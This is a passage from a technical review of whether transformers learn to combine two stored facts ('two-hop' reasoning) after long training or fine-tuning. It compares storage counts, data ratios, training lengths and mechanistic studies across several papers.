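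In the trained network, the lower layers look up the first fact, so by layer 5 the state at the position of the first relation holds the bridge entity (Michelle in the example). The lower layers also carry the second relation, "born in", to layer 5 without using it. The upper layers (5 to 8) then combine Michelle with "born in" to look up the second fact and produce 1964.

They also applied these methods to copies of the network saved during training. When training accuracy saturated, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5, but replacing the state that held it had little effect on the answer. The network was probably still mapping each whole question directly to a memorized answer. During the long delay, the answer came to depend much more on the bridge entity, and the second relation became easier to read at layer 5. The second lookup was therefore forming gradually in the upper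 layers, much as the modular-addition circuit formed during its plateau.

The network had answered these training questions correctly all along, so the change was in how it arrived at the answers. The fifth criterion for grokking requires this kind of evidence.

### Counting the facts each circuit must store

To explain why the network switches, Wang and colleagues apply Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency account, approximating each circuit's efficiency by the number of facts it stores. A memorizing circuit stores every atomic fact and every inferred fact. The generalizing circuit stores every atomic fact in its lower layers, and its upper layers store a second copy of the atomic facts that training questions use as second hops, so it needs to store at most twice the number of atomic facts.

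Suppose there are 100 atomic facts, all of them chained, and 100φ inferred facts, each of which uses a random atomic fact as its second hop. The memorizing circuit stores 100 + 100φ facts. The generalizing circuit stores about 100 + 100(1 − e^(−φ)), where the second term is the expected number of different atomic facts that serve as second hops.

| φ | Inferred facts | Stored by memorizing | Stored by the rule | Ratio |
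|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 50 | 150 | 139 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 163 | 1.2 |
| 3.6 | 360 | 460 | 197 | 2.3 |
| 7.2 | 720 | 820 | 200 | 4.1 |
| 18 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 200 | 9.5 |

Each additional inferred fact is one more answer to memorize, but applying the rule to it soon requires no extra storage, because the upper layers already hold the fact the rule needs. A higher φ therefore increases the rule's storage advantage over memorization, so the model should switch from memorized answers to the rule sooner.

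Consistent with this, generalization in the experiments came faster as φ rose, and at φ = 18 the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before training accuracy had saturated. With enough inferred facts in the training set, then, the network learns the rule without delay, which qualifies the claim by Wang and colleagues that transformers learn to chain facts only through grokking. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, repeats that claim in general terms.

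The count is less informative when φ is low. The rule's total is never larger than the total for memorizing, because each inferred fact adds at most one second copy to the rule's total. But the count leaves out whatever weights the network needs to pass the bridge entity from one lookup to the next. When the two totals are nearly equal, including those weights could make memorizing the smaller solution. The count also doesn't estimate how many steps the switch will take.

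φ can also be read as a measure of how many of the possible two-hop combinations the training set contains. Each of the 38,000 chained facts can lead to about 19 others, which gives about 722,000 combinations. The training set contains 38% of them at φ = 7.2 and 95% at φ = 18. Raising φ is therefore much like training on a larger part of the division table. Each entity in these experiments had 20 relations, so the results can't separate the effect of the difficulty of memorizing from the advantage of having fewer missing combinations to infer.

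### More facts or more combinations

Other researchers, including Varma and colleagues, had attributed the effect of data to its amount. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) defines the critical data size as the smallest number of examples at which a model that fits its training set also reaches its best test accuracy.

On addition modulo 113, dataset size had much the same effect that Nanda and colleagues had found. With 1,500 examples or fewer, test accuracy stayed below 50%. Near the critical size of about 2,000 examples, a one-layer transformer took about 3,500 steps to generalize. With more data, it took about 500 steps, roughly as long as it took to memorize the training examples.

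The threshold was much less distinct for ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, starting with weights ten times the usual size. Test accuracy stayed at about 50% for roughly 350,000 steps, then rose to 87%. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, cutting the training set to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points, and the rise in test accuracy was delayed only with the smaller set.

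Wang and colleagues tested the size explanation by increasing the number of entities while keeping φ at 9. The training set grew, but the gap in epochs between fitting it and generalizing stayed about the same. They concluded that the critical factor is the data's distribution (the ratio of inferred to atomic facts), not its size.

A larger training set has more steps per epoch, so since the gap in epochs is constant, the larger runs must have gone through more weight-decay time constants before generalizing. This is further evidence that weight decay alone doesn't determine the delay.

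The apparent conflict between the two accounts comes partly from how data was added. The addition table has a fixed size, so each extra training example covers more of it. Wang and colleagues instead added new entities, each with its own facts to learn, and kept coverage constant. For a fine-tuning set made of facts, their result suggests that adding questions about the same facts would shorten the delay, while adding more facts with the same number of questions per fact would not. Film reviews have no atomic facts to count, so the number of examples is the only available measure.

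### Why isolated facts fail in the second hop

The circuit also explains why the network can't combine isolated facts. Training favors copying a fact into the upper layers only if some training question uses that fact as a second hop, and isolated facts never appear in such questions. When Wang and colleagues tested the network on questions about isolated facts, they found the correct bridge entity at layer 5. The first lookup had worked, but the second failed because the upper layers didn't contain the second fact.

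If this is right, an isolated fact should still work as a first hop. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that combine an isolated fact with a chained one. In both studies, the network eventually answered questions with the isolated fact in the first hop, though later than questions made only of chained facts. The improvement was only partial in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The network failed throughout training in both studies when the isolated fact was in the second hop.

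Zhang and colleagues also found a reason why these abilities appear in this order. They replaced the layer-5 state that held the bridge entity with a state from a different fact ending in the same entity. For example, "Michelle" reached as someone's wife might be replaced with "Michelle" reached as someone else's sister. Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong, so the network was representing the same entity differently depending on which fact led to it. Accuracy on new questions rose as these representations became interchangeable, which happened first for chained facts and later for isolated ones.

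The upper layers remained the obstacle. When the network recalls a single fact, the answer is already present at layer 5, and Zhang and colleagues found that the remaining layers convert it into output almost linearly. Training on isolated facts therefore teaches the upper layers to output an answer but not to retrieve one. When the researchers further trained only those layers on isolated facts presented as internal states, performance on the failing questions improved substantially.

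The comparison task tests this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and asked the network which of two entities was older or younger. They again kept some facts isolated, this time 10%. The network generalized late, as before, but it also learned to compare entities using isolated facts. The lower layers look up both values in parallel and the upper layers compare them, so the network needs to store each fact only once.

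Wang and colleagues also removed the isolated facts from training and gave the network some comparisons between entities with known and unknown values. It learned to compare two entities with unknown values with 99.3% accuracy (chance is one third). It had also inferred most of the missing values, so extended training can do more than connect facts the network already has.

One way to improve performance on two-hop questions is to share weights between layers, so that they have access to the same facts. When Wang and colleagues used the same weights for the first four layers and the last four, the network learned to combine isolated facts, although much more slowly than chained ones. Zhang and colleagues also succeeded with shared weights.

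Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard design and changed the training data. They showed the network each atomic fact a second time, with a placeholder that moved its relation to where the second relation appears in a two-hop question. In a small graph of 200 entities, the network then generalized completely, after a delay, to two-hop questions built from facts that no training question had combined.

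The added format worked only under certain conditions. When Venuto and Venuto used it only for isolated facts, the network failed to combine them, so chained facts had to appear in the same format. When only some of the isolated facts had the new format, generalization was partial. Without any two-hop training questions, the network failed on chained facts as well. Training for 2 million steps did not fix the original failure, but adding the format under these conditions did, so the failure is not a fixed limit of the architecture. In fine-tuning, the format of a new fact may therefore matter more than how long the model trains on it.

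### Facts from Wikipedia

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, moved the experiment to real facts from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that each require several pieces of information from Wikipedia. The original data have a φ of only about 0.5. To raise it, they used a language model to generate more facts and questions. They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer from random weights for up to 300,000 steps.

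For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they expanded 120 atomic facts and 60 questions into 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions, which gave a ratio of questions to facts (φ) of 8. Accuracy on isolated facts rose late in training to 96%, compared with 59% for the model trained without the added data. For two-hop questions, they expanded the data to 800 facts and 5,000 questions, a φ of 6.25. Accuracy reached 93% on new combinations of chained facts but only 7% on isolated facts.

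Wang and colleagues found the same division between comparison and two-hop questions with invented facts, which makes this result more credible. But "real-world" is a generous description of the data, because most of the comparison facts and nearly all of the questions were generated. Abramov and colleagues also report the best of three runs, although they say the runs differed by only one or two percentage points.

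They attribute the improvement to φ and treat 3.6 as an approximate minimum. Their experiment can't establish this, because the expanded comparison set was also 50 times as large as the original. Wang and colleagues found slower generalization at lower values of φ but didn't identify a threshold.

The limit they derive for φ is more useful. In a randomly connected set of facts, the two-hop φ can't exceed the average number of facts per entity, even if the training set includes every possible question. Wang and colleagues could reach a φ of 18 because their graph had 20 facts per entity. A fine-tuning set with three facts about each person could reach only about 3. Adding more facts that link the same people would raise this limit, but adding more people wouldn't.

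Some of the generated facts were false. Abramov and colleagues found that this didn't prevent generalization and might even help it, though they warn that false facts could obscure true ones. A pretrained model has more true facts that could be obscured than a network trained from scratch, which starts with none.

### Longer chains need many more questions

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, asked how much training data a transformer needs as the chain of facts gets longer. They divided 500 entities into five groups of 100 and linked each entity to 20 in the next group. All questions started from the same group. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 12 layers, from random weights, with an updated method for representing word positions.

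Trained on 20,000 two-hop questions, the model answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. With the same number of three-hop questions, it answered only 2.5% correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing. It needed 200,000 questions to pass 80% on three hops and 2 million to pass 80% on four. These are only 25% and 12.5% of the possible questions, respectively, but the number needed grows very quickly with each added hop.

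The growth came mainly from the number of ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough. Starting with two-hop questions and gradually adding longer ones also reduced the number of four-hop questions required, from 2 million to 100,000, whereas mixing all the lengths from the start helped only modestly.

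These figures may overstate how much data is necessary. Most runs lasted 20,000 steps, and the longest single-stage runs lasted 40,000. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the network had generalized very little by step 14,000 and needed roughly 700,000 steps to generalize. Networks trained on less data generalize later, so some that seemed unable to generalize in the short runs might have done so with more training.

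Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained version of GPT-2 on the same data. On the larger dataset, it again needed 200,000 three-hop and 2 million four-hop questions. On a smaller dataset, it did worse than the network trained from random weights. With 20,000 three-hop questions, for example, it scored 45.4%, compared with 99.9%. These results suggest that GPT-2's pretraining supplied little of the ability to chain facts. They don't establish that pretraining was harmful, because the two models represented word positions differently and the fine-tuning results came from single runs with settings chosen for the model trained from scratch.

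### Fine-tuning a network that has already grokked

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network until it grokked and then taught it new facts, a setup closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They also dispute the usual account of what grokking does.

They used the same kind of graph as Wang and colleagues, with 2,000 entities and 40,000 atomic facts, but their transformer reused the same weights at different depths. They set φ to 18, where Wang and colleagues had found almost no delay for chained facts. Grokking in this study therefore means the late rise in accuracy on isolated facts, which a standard transformer trained on these data never shows.

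Training accuracy saturated at about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens began to reveal the correct bridge entity for questions about isolated facts. The network then learned to use the bridge entity, and accuracy stabilized after about a million steps, for a delay ratio of about 10.

He and colleagues then trained another network with extra questions that paired isolated facts with chained ones, so that each isolated fact appeared in training in the same hop as in the test. They still held out every question made of two isolated facts for testing. Within 300,000 steps, the network could answer these questions, and whenever it answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable in its middle layers. They conclude that the network learns the reasoning path early from chained facts and gradually connects the remaining facts to it over long training, so grokking doesn't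 create a new way of reasoning.

This is plausible for isolated facts, but it doesn't refute the earlier account of chained ones. At φ = 18 the network learns to combine chained facts almost at once, so it doesn't rely on memorized answers for long. The evidence from the logit lens is also weaker than that from causal tracing. In the network Wang and colleagues studied, the bridge entity was readable at layer 5 before the answer depended on it, so finding the same entity in two networks doesn't prove that both use it in the same way.

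In another run, He and colleagues added training questions that used isolated facts only as second hops. Accuracy again rose late, but the bridge entity wasn't readable in the middle layers, so the network was apparently reaching its answers some other way. They call this "fake grokking", which learning curves alone may not reveal. They couldn't determine how common it is, because a single run often takes more than a million steps.

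For the fine-tuning experiment, they invented 2,000 new atomic facts by giving existing entities relations they had not had before. To prevent forgetting, they mixed in 8,000 of the original chained facts and every two-hop question answerable from those 8,000. None of the training questions used a new fact.

The network memorized the new facts, but what it could do with them depended on their position.

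- When a new fact was the first hop and an old fact the second, the grokked network could often find the bridge entity, and then completed the second hop without further training.
- When a new fact was the second hop, the network found the bridge entity but failed to produce the answer.
- The network with "fake grokking" memorized the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones in either position.

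The network trained on the extra questions for both hops transferred its ability just as well as the one that had grokked over a million steps. He and colleagues therefore recommend training until grokking only when examples of chained facts are scarce. With enough examples, training can stop once the network fits its data.

The failure in the second hop is surprising, because shared weights should make a fact available to both lookups. But during fine-tuning, the new facts were like the isolated facts in the original training, which had taken up to a million steps to become usable. The fine-tuning set also contained fewer combinations. If He and colleagues chose the 8,000 old facts at random, each entity kept about four of them, which allows about 32,000 two-hop questions and a φ of 4 instead of 18. The original grokking let the network use a new fact in the first hop without relearning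 how, but they say the fact would need either another grokking phase or much more fine-tuning data before it worked reliably.

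## Facts fine-tuned into language models that they cannot combine

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned several much larger language models on pairs of invented facts and found no sign that the models could combine the facts without writing out the intermediate step. This is the most direct evidence against grokking in fine-tuning, but it is weaker than it looks because the runs were short and the test questions were of a kind that even grokked networks usually fail.

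### Fictional couples and their birthplaces

Each item in the dataset is a chain of three invented names. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. Since all three are fictional, a model can't have learned the answer during pretraining.

Balesni and colleagues made 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training set contained both facts and the two-hop question, once with a direct answer and once with an answer that names the spouse first (a chain of thought). These chains were meant to teach the model how to combine facts. For the other 243, the training set contained only the two separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for testing. They worded every question and answer in 30 ways, which gave 68,580 training examples.

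They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The standard run lasted one epoch, or about 4,286 steps with a batch size of 16, and used no weight decay.

All four models learned the individual facts and answered the test questions well when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer directly, they stayed at chance, and Llama got none of the questions right.

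The test loss showed no progress either. Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. For Llama and Qwen, the two were nearly identical throughout training, so the models' direct answers contained almost no information about the right city. The pass-or-fail score was therefore not hiding a slow improvement. The models could still have been changing internally, since the test loss of the modular-addition network also showed no improvement while its circuit was forming.

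### Conditions that change the result

The models did better when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document, and Llama answered some of the test questions directly. But Balesni and colleagues point out that a document mentioning both Russ and Showing lets the model learn a direct link between them, so this success may not involve combining facts. When they put facts about ten other couples between the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance, although the loss remained slightly better than chance.

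Llama also answered some questions directly, without any fine-tuning, when the prompt contained the two facts mixed with facts about ten other couples. There it could read both facts from the prompt instead of recalling them from its weights.

In one variation, Balesni and colleagues tested whether Llama could combine an invented fact with a real one. They taught it, for instance, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked two-hop questions such as who created her favorite language or when it was released. They used 17 datasets of about 20 facts each. Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and knew roughly 65% of the real ones, but it directly answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions, after only about 100 training steps.

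This result changed the paper's conclusion. The first version presented the failures as evidence that language models lack a general ability to combine facts internally. The revised version, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, concludes that they have this ability and that the outcome depends heavily on experimental design.

Balesni and colleagues found the contrast surprising and did not explain it. Preliminary runs indicated that the learning rate, the number of epochs and the use of paraphrases were not responsible. The from-scratch experiments offer a likely explanation. In those experiments, models could use a fact that had never been part of a chain as the first hop but not as the second. Nadia's favorite language is a first hop, and facts about Scala had probably appeared in many contexts in Llama's pretraining data. In the fully fictional test, the second hop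 was also new.

### Supervising the intermediate step

Balesni and colleagues also tried to push the model toward the right computation. In one experiment, they trained different layers on different facts so that the model would store first-hop facts in earlier layers than second-hop facts. The test loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

In another experiment, they added a second term to the loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity (Hay, in the example) in its middle layers. One version compared the internal state with the token that the model would output for Hay, and the other compared it with the token's input embedding. Neither version improved direct answers. The added loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed high on the test questions, so the model had learned which bridge entity went with each training question but not how to look up the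 bridge entity for a new question.

This differs from the network of Wang and colleagues, which found the right bridge entity even for isolated facts. But He and colleagues' network did so only after its training accuracy had saturated. The fine-tuned Llama may have been at an earlier stage, though the architectures and measurements differ too much to be sure.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, had more success with a different target. Shi changed real facts, such as a person's country of citizenship, in three pretrained models, then asked two-hop questions that combined a changed fact with one the model already knew, such as who leads that country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled at least 97% of the changed facts but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly.

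Shi then replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state for "that person's country" with the original model's state when it read the new country's name. This raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55% for several differently fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The models could evidently do the second lookup once they had a suitable representation of the bridge entity. Adding a loss term that trained Qwen2.5-7B to produce that representation raised its two-hop accuracy from 30% to 71%. The original model scored 54% on the same chains with its own unedited facts.

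Shi describes this as lifting the two-hop curse, but the method hasn't been shown to overcome the complete failure. Shi's tests, including the one borrowed from Balesni and colleagues, always relied on a second fact from pretraining, and Llama had already scored about 20% on that kind of question. The experiment shows that the wrong internal representation can block a two-hop answer even when the model knows both facts, but not whether longer training would eventually correct that representation. Fine-tuning on one changed fact lasted only about 80 steps (40 epochs of seven sentences, in batches of four).

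### How much depends on pretraining

Nobody outside the companies that built these models knows exactly which facts appeared together in the pretraining data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes (such as a birthday and an employer), one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy came from their own group.

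The pretraining text for the exposed group could include two-hop statements such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford," while the text for the held-out group contained only single facts. Karmim and colleagues tried nine mixtures of added text, some in ordinary sentences and some in a structured format of entities, relations and values. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on questions about three-quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and the held-out group.

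| Text added for the exposed group | Two-hop accuracy, exposed test people | Two-hop accuracy, held-out people |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the name out | 54% | 1% |
| Structured statements that leave the name out | 71% | 1% |
| All four kinds of two-hop statement | 76% | 1% |

These figures are for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, and a Llama-style model of the same size showed the same pattern. The model with no added text recalled 97% of single facts in both test groups, so missing knowledge didn't cause its failure on two-hop questions.

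The 76% probably overstates how well the model combines facts. The two-hop statements covered the whole exposed group, including the people reserved for testing, so the pretraining text may have stated many of the test answers outright. Fine-tuning would then only have taught the model to retrieve those answers when asked. The table fits this reading, since the only statements that helped on their own had the same form as the questions, with the name left out. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable rule.

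The failure on the held-out group is more convincing. The model trained on 39.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 385 million of these were unique in the best mixture, so the model saw its data roughly 100 times on average. Even then, training on two-hop statements about 50,000 people didn't help it combine facts about the people in the held-out group.

The combined evidence supports the claim that, for a model to combine two facts, the second must have appeared in a form that prepares the model to use it as the second hop. Karmim and colleagues' conclusion that combining facts requires exposure to two-hop contexts in pretraining is too broad. Llama combined facts about Nadia, who didn't exist before fine-tuning, with facts about Scala. Venuto and Venuto also got a small network to combine isolated facts by repeating each one in a format that resembled a second hop. Karmim and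 colleagues never tested a held-out person whose friend belonged to the exposed group, because friends and enemies always came from the same group.

### How the fine-tuning runs compare with the from-scratch run

The 243 test chains of Balesni and colleagues consist entirely of isolated facts, which Wang and colleagues' network never learned to combine.

The fictional couples also left no new combinations of chained facts to test, the kind of question that network succeeded on. No chain connects to another, so the 900 facts in the 450 training chains can form only 450 two-hop combinations, all of which were in the training set. Even if Llama had switched from memorized answers to a general rule for these facts, its test score might not have changed. The held-out group in the experiment by Karmim and colleagues has the same problem.

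The inferred-to-atomic ratio, φ, was also low. It was 0.5 (450/900) in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the highest value their design allowed, compared with 7.2 in the main from-scratch run. Wang and colleagues' storage count shows why this matters.

- To memorize the training chains, a model stores 900 atomic facts and 450 two-hop answers, or 1,350 facts.
- To use the rule, it stores 900 atomic facts in its lower layers and second copies of the 450 that serve as second hops, which is also 1,350.

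The rule therefore saves no storage, whereas at a φ of 7.2 memorizing takes about four times as much storage as the rule. The count is only a rough guide for a pretrained model, which may already have learned part of how to chain facts. But if grokking depends on the rule being the more efficient solution, training on this dataset would do little to move the model from memorizing to the rule. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed ratio might put too little pressure on the model to learn the rule. They add that natural pretraining data may not have a high ratio either, which is a fair defense of the experiment as a study of ordinary language models.

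| | Balesni and colleagues | Karmim and colleagues, fine-tuning | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| φ | 0.5 | about 2 | 7.2 |
| Steps | about 4,286 | 150,000 (Llama-style model) | about 700,000 to generalize |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Decay time constant (steps) | infinite | about 333,000 | 100,000 |
| Held-out chained facts in new combinations | none | uncertain | yes |

The two experiments differ even more in training length than in φ. Wang and colleagues' network took about 23 passes through its data to fit the training set and more than 1,100 to generalize. Balesni and colleagues trained their models on each fact 30 times, in different wordings. By this measure, they stopped roughly where the long plateau began in the from-scratch experiment. Balesni and colleagues say the earlier network trained for 50 epochs, but 50 was the ratio of its generalization time to its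 fitting time.

The number of passes is an imperfect comparison because a pretrained model might fit its data much sooner. If Llama had fitted its training set a tenth of the way through the run, reaching a delay ratio of 50 would have taken about 21,000 steps, or five epochs. If it had fitted the set only at the end, it would have taken about 214,000 steps. Both are much longer than the standard run.

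The lack of weight decay doesn't by itself exclude grokking, but a longer run with the same settings could stall through softmax collapse.

Karmim and colleagues trained for longer, but in their baseline, which had no two-hop statements in pretraining, the LoRA model correctly answered at most 8% of two-hop questions about the exposed group. It never fitted the questions it was supposed to generalize from, so the result doesn't meet the first criterion for testing grokking. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on those questions to 99%, but accuracy on single facts about held-out people fell to 1%, so the model had forgotten the facts it needed to combine and longer training wouldn't have helped.

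The negative result is therefore strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to combine two new facts, but weak evidence about what would happen if training continued far past memorization on suitable data.

### What a fair test would need

The dataset would need many relations per person, because φ can't exceed the average number of facts per entity. For example, 200 fictional people, each linked to others by ten relations, would give 2,000 facts. If researchers set aside 100 facts as isolated, the other 1,900 would allow about 18,000 two-hop questions. Training on 13,680 of these would give a φ of 7.2 and leave more than 4,000 new combinations for testing. Researchers could use the isolated facts to test each hop separately.

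With five wordings of each fact and question, the training set would have 78,400 examples, only slightly more than the original. In batches of 16, one epoch would take 4,900 steps and fifty would take 245,000. At one step per second, fifty epochs would take just under three days, which is feasible. All the single facts would have to stay in the training data throughout to prevent the forgetting that Karmim and colleagues saw.

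The researchers would also need to confirm that the model had fitted its training questions and was still receiving useful gradients. Comparing runs with several strengths of weight decay, ideally with LoRA, would show whether decay affects the delay. If accuracy on new combinations rose late, patching the bridge entity's representation before and after the rise would help show whether the model had changed how it answered.

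In the closest existing experiment, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 and tested it on new combinations of facts that also appeared in two-hop training questions. It answered 93.7% of these test questions correctly on the smaller dataset. A pretrained model can therefore learn to chain facts during fine-tuning when the data contain enough combinations. They reported final accuracy but not how it changed during training, so it's unclear whether GPT-2 learned to chain facts while fitting the training set or only long afterward.

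## The lag between recalling a fine-tuned fact and using it

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested newer models after every epoch of fine-tuning and found that they took only a few epochs longer to combine new facts than to recall them. In most settings, however, the models never learned to combine the majority of the facts.

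### New facts, and questions that never appear in training

Dai and colleagues took their facts from the biomedical and academic-paper parts of STaRK, a collection of real-world knowledge. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models and three Llama 3 models, ranging from about 1 to 8 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, no model correctly answered more than 6% of 1,000 sampled single-fact questions, so nearly all the facts were new to the models.

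The training data contained only questions about single facts. The test questions combined them in two ways.

- Chaining. The model learns that the protein IGFBP3 is present in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asks which drug targets the proteins present in the embryo.
- Intersection. The model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin, that ALB also carries propiolactone and, as a distraction, that acitretin can cause tinnitus. The test question asks which protein carries both drugs.

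The training data contained no two-hop questions, so φ, the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, was zero and every fact appeared only on its own. The network that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch never learned to combine such facts. If a fine-tuned model does combine them, that ability must come largely from pretraining.

### A lag of a few epochs

To measure the lag, the researchers took 100 questions of each type and, for each question, trained a fresh copy of the model for 30 epochs on only the facts behind it. They recorded the epoch when the model first recalled all the facts and the epoch when it began to answer the test question correctly ten times in a row. The table gives the averages for the biomedical facts and the delay ratios calculated from them.

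| Model | Chaining, recall → use (epochs) | Delay ratio | Final chaining accuracy | Intersection, recall → use (epochs) | Delay ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **LoRA** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.9 → 16.9 | 1.6 | 33% | 6.3 → 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.9 → 16.9 | 1.6 | 32% | 6.0 → 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.8 → 15.9 | 1.6 | 32% | 5.6 → 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.4 → 15.0 | 1.4 | 30% | 5.8 → 8.0 | 1.4 |
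| **Full fine-tuning** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.1 → 4.4 | 2.1 | 59% | 1.9 → 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.5 → 4.6 | 1.8 | 61% | 2.2 → 14.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 → 7.1 | 2.7 | 30% | 2.1 → 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4 → 7.9 | 3.3 | 32% | 2.3 → 12.4 | 5.4 |

The delay ratios for chaining run from 1.4 to 3.3, compared with about 50 for Wang and colleagues' network. The ratios for intersection under full fine-tuning are higher, reaching 6.4, which is close to the 7 to 10 of the modular-addition network. But the models memorized these facts in about two epochs, so even a short lag produces a large ratio. Final accuracy on intersection was 85–94%.

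The average times exclude the runs that never reached ten correct answers in a row. For Llama 3.2 3B with full fine-tuning, 68% of the chaining answers were still wrong at the end, so the ratio of 3.3 describes only a minority of the questions. The average recall time, however, includes every run that memorized its facts, even those that never learned to use them. If the successful runs memorized unusually early or late, the ratio would be somewhat inaccurate.

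The experiment also couldn't have detected a long delay. A model that needs ten correct epochs out of 30 must start by epoch 21, so one that recalls its facts at epoch 10.4 can't have a ratio much above 2. The first version of Dai and colleagues' paper gave a window of two epochs instead of ten but the same average chaining times for Llama 3.2 3B, so the exact rule is uncertain. The shorter window would only move the limit to about epoch 28.

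These runs are very short. A chaining run has two training facts and a batch size of 1, so 30 epochs are only 60 steps. Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA recalled its facts after about 21 steps and chained them after about 30. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, the decay time constant is 5 million steps, so weight decay can't have caused the improvement. A single run took at most 11 minutes, so training for ten or even a hundred times as long would have been practical.

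### A possible shortcut in the timed runs

With so few facts, a model might also find the right answer without chaining them. After many passes over two answers, IGFBP3 and mecasermin, it could answer "mecasermin" to any question that begins with "Which drug targets". Choosing at random between the two would be right half the time. In the intersection example, ALB is the answer to two of the three training questions. Dai and colleagues note that intersection is easier because its answer often matches a memorized one.

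The runs with more facts somewhat support this suspicion. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B on different numbers of facts, chaining accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% for every set of at least 100 facts, although the model recalled nearly all of them. In the ten-fact run, it answered two of five chaining questions correctly. But the larger runs also used a higher learning rate and stricter scoring than the timed ones, so the shortcut is not the only possible reason for the difference.

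The main large runs used LoRA to train on 1,000 facts for 50 epochs (5,000 steps). All six models recalled at least 97% of the facts, but their final chaining accuracy was only 8–18% on biomedical facts and 5–8% on academic ones. Dai and colleagues plotted full learning curves for two Qwen models on the academic facts. Recall passed 95% by epochs 12 to 16, while chaining accuracy never exceeded 10% after epoch 5 and ended at 5%. Chaining accuracy therefore showed no late rise, even though training lasted three or four times as long as memorization took.

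### Moving a representation to another layer

Dai and colleagues developed self-patching, a version of activation patching, to find out why the models couldn't use facts they had stored. It works as follows for the question about the embryo.

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the question and save its internal state at the word "embryo" after one layer, such as layer 21.
2. Run the same question again, but replace the state at "embryo" after another layer, such as layer 14, with the saved one.
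3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

A model with 28 layers has 784 pairs of source and target layers. In 28 of them, the source and target are the same layer, so nothing changes. These 28 pairs form the diagonal of a map that shows which moves lead to the right answer.

Ordinary causal tracing needs a question the model already answers correctly. Self-patching also works on questions the model gets wrong, because it only moves a state the model has already computed. If the patch corrects the answer, the model probably had the necessary information but in the wrong layer.

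Moving a state from layer 21 to layer 14 lets layers 15 to 21 process it again. This fits the explanation for why models trained from scratch fail to use isolated facts in the second hop. If the first lookup finishes in a late layer and the second fact is stored only in earlier layers, returning the result to an earlier layer could let the model complete the second lookup.

The most effective source layers formed two clusters, one early and one late, and states from both worked best when moved into the middle layers. Moving an early state forward skips layers instead of repeating them, so late processing can't be the whole problem. Dai and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call knowledge–circuit misalignment, in which the model stores the fact in a form that allows recall but doesn't make it available to the middle layers that combine facts.

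### How a fact becomes usable during training

Dai and colleagues repeated the scan on saved copies of the model from different epochs. Before the model had memorized the facts, moving its states rarely helped. Around the time it memorized them, some moves began to produce the right answer, although the unpatched model still failed. More pairs of layers became effective with further training. In successful runs, the effective region reached the diagonal, meaning the model answered correctly without help. In the other runs, the region stopped growing before reaching the diagonal.

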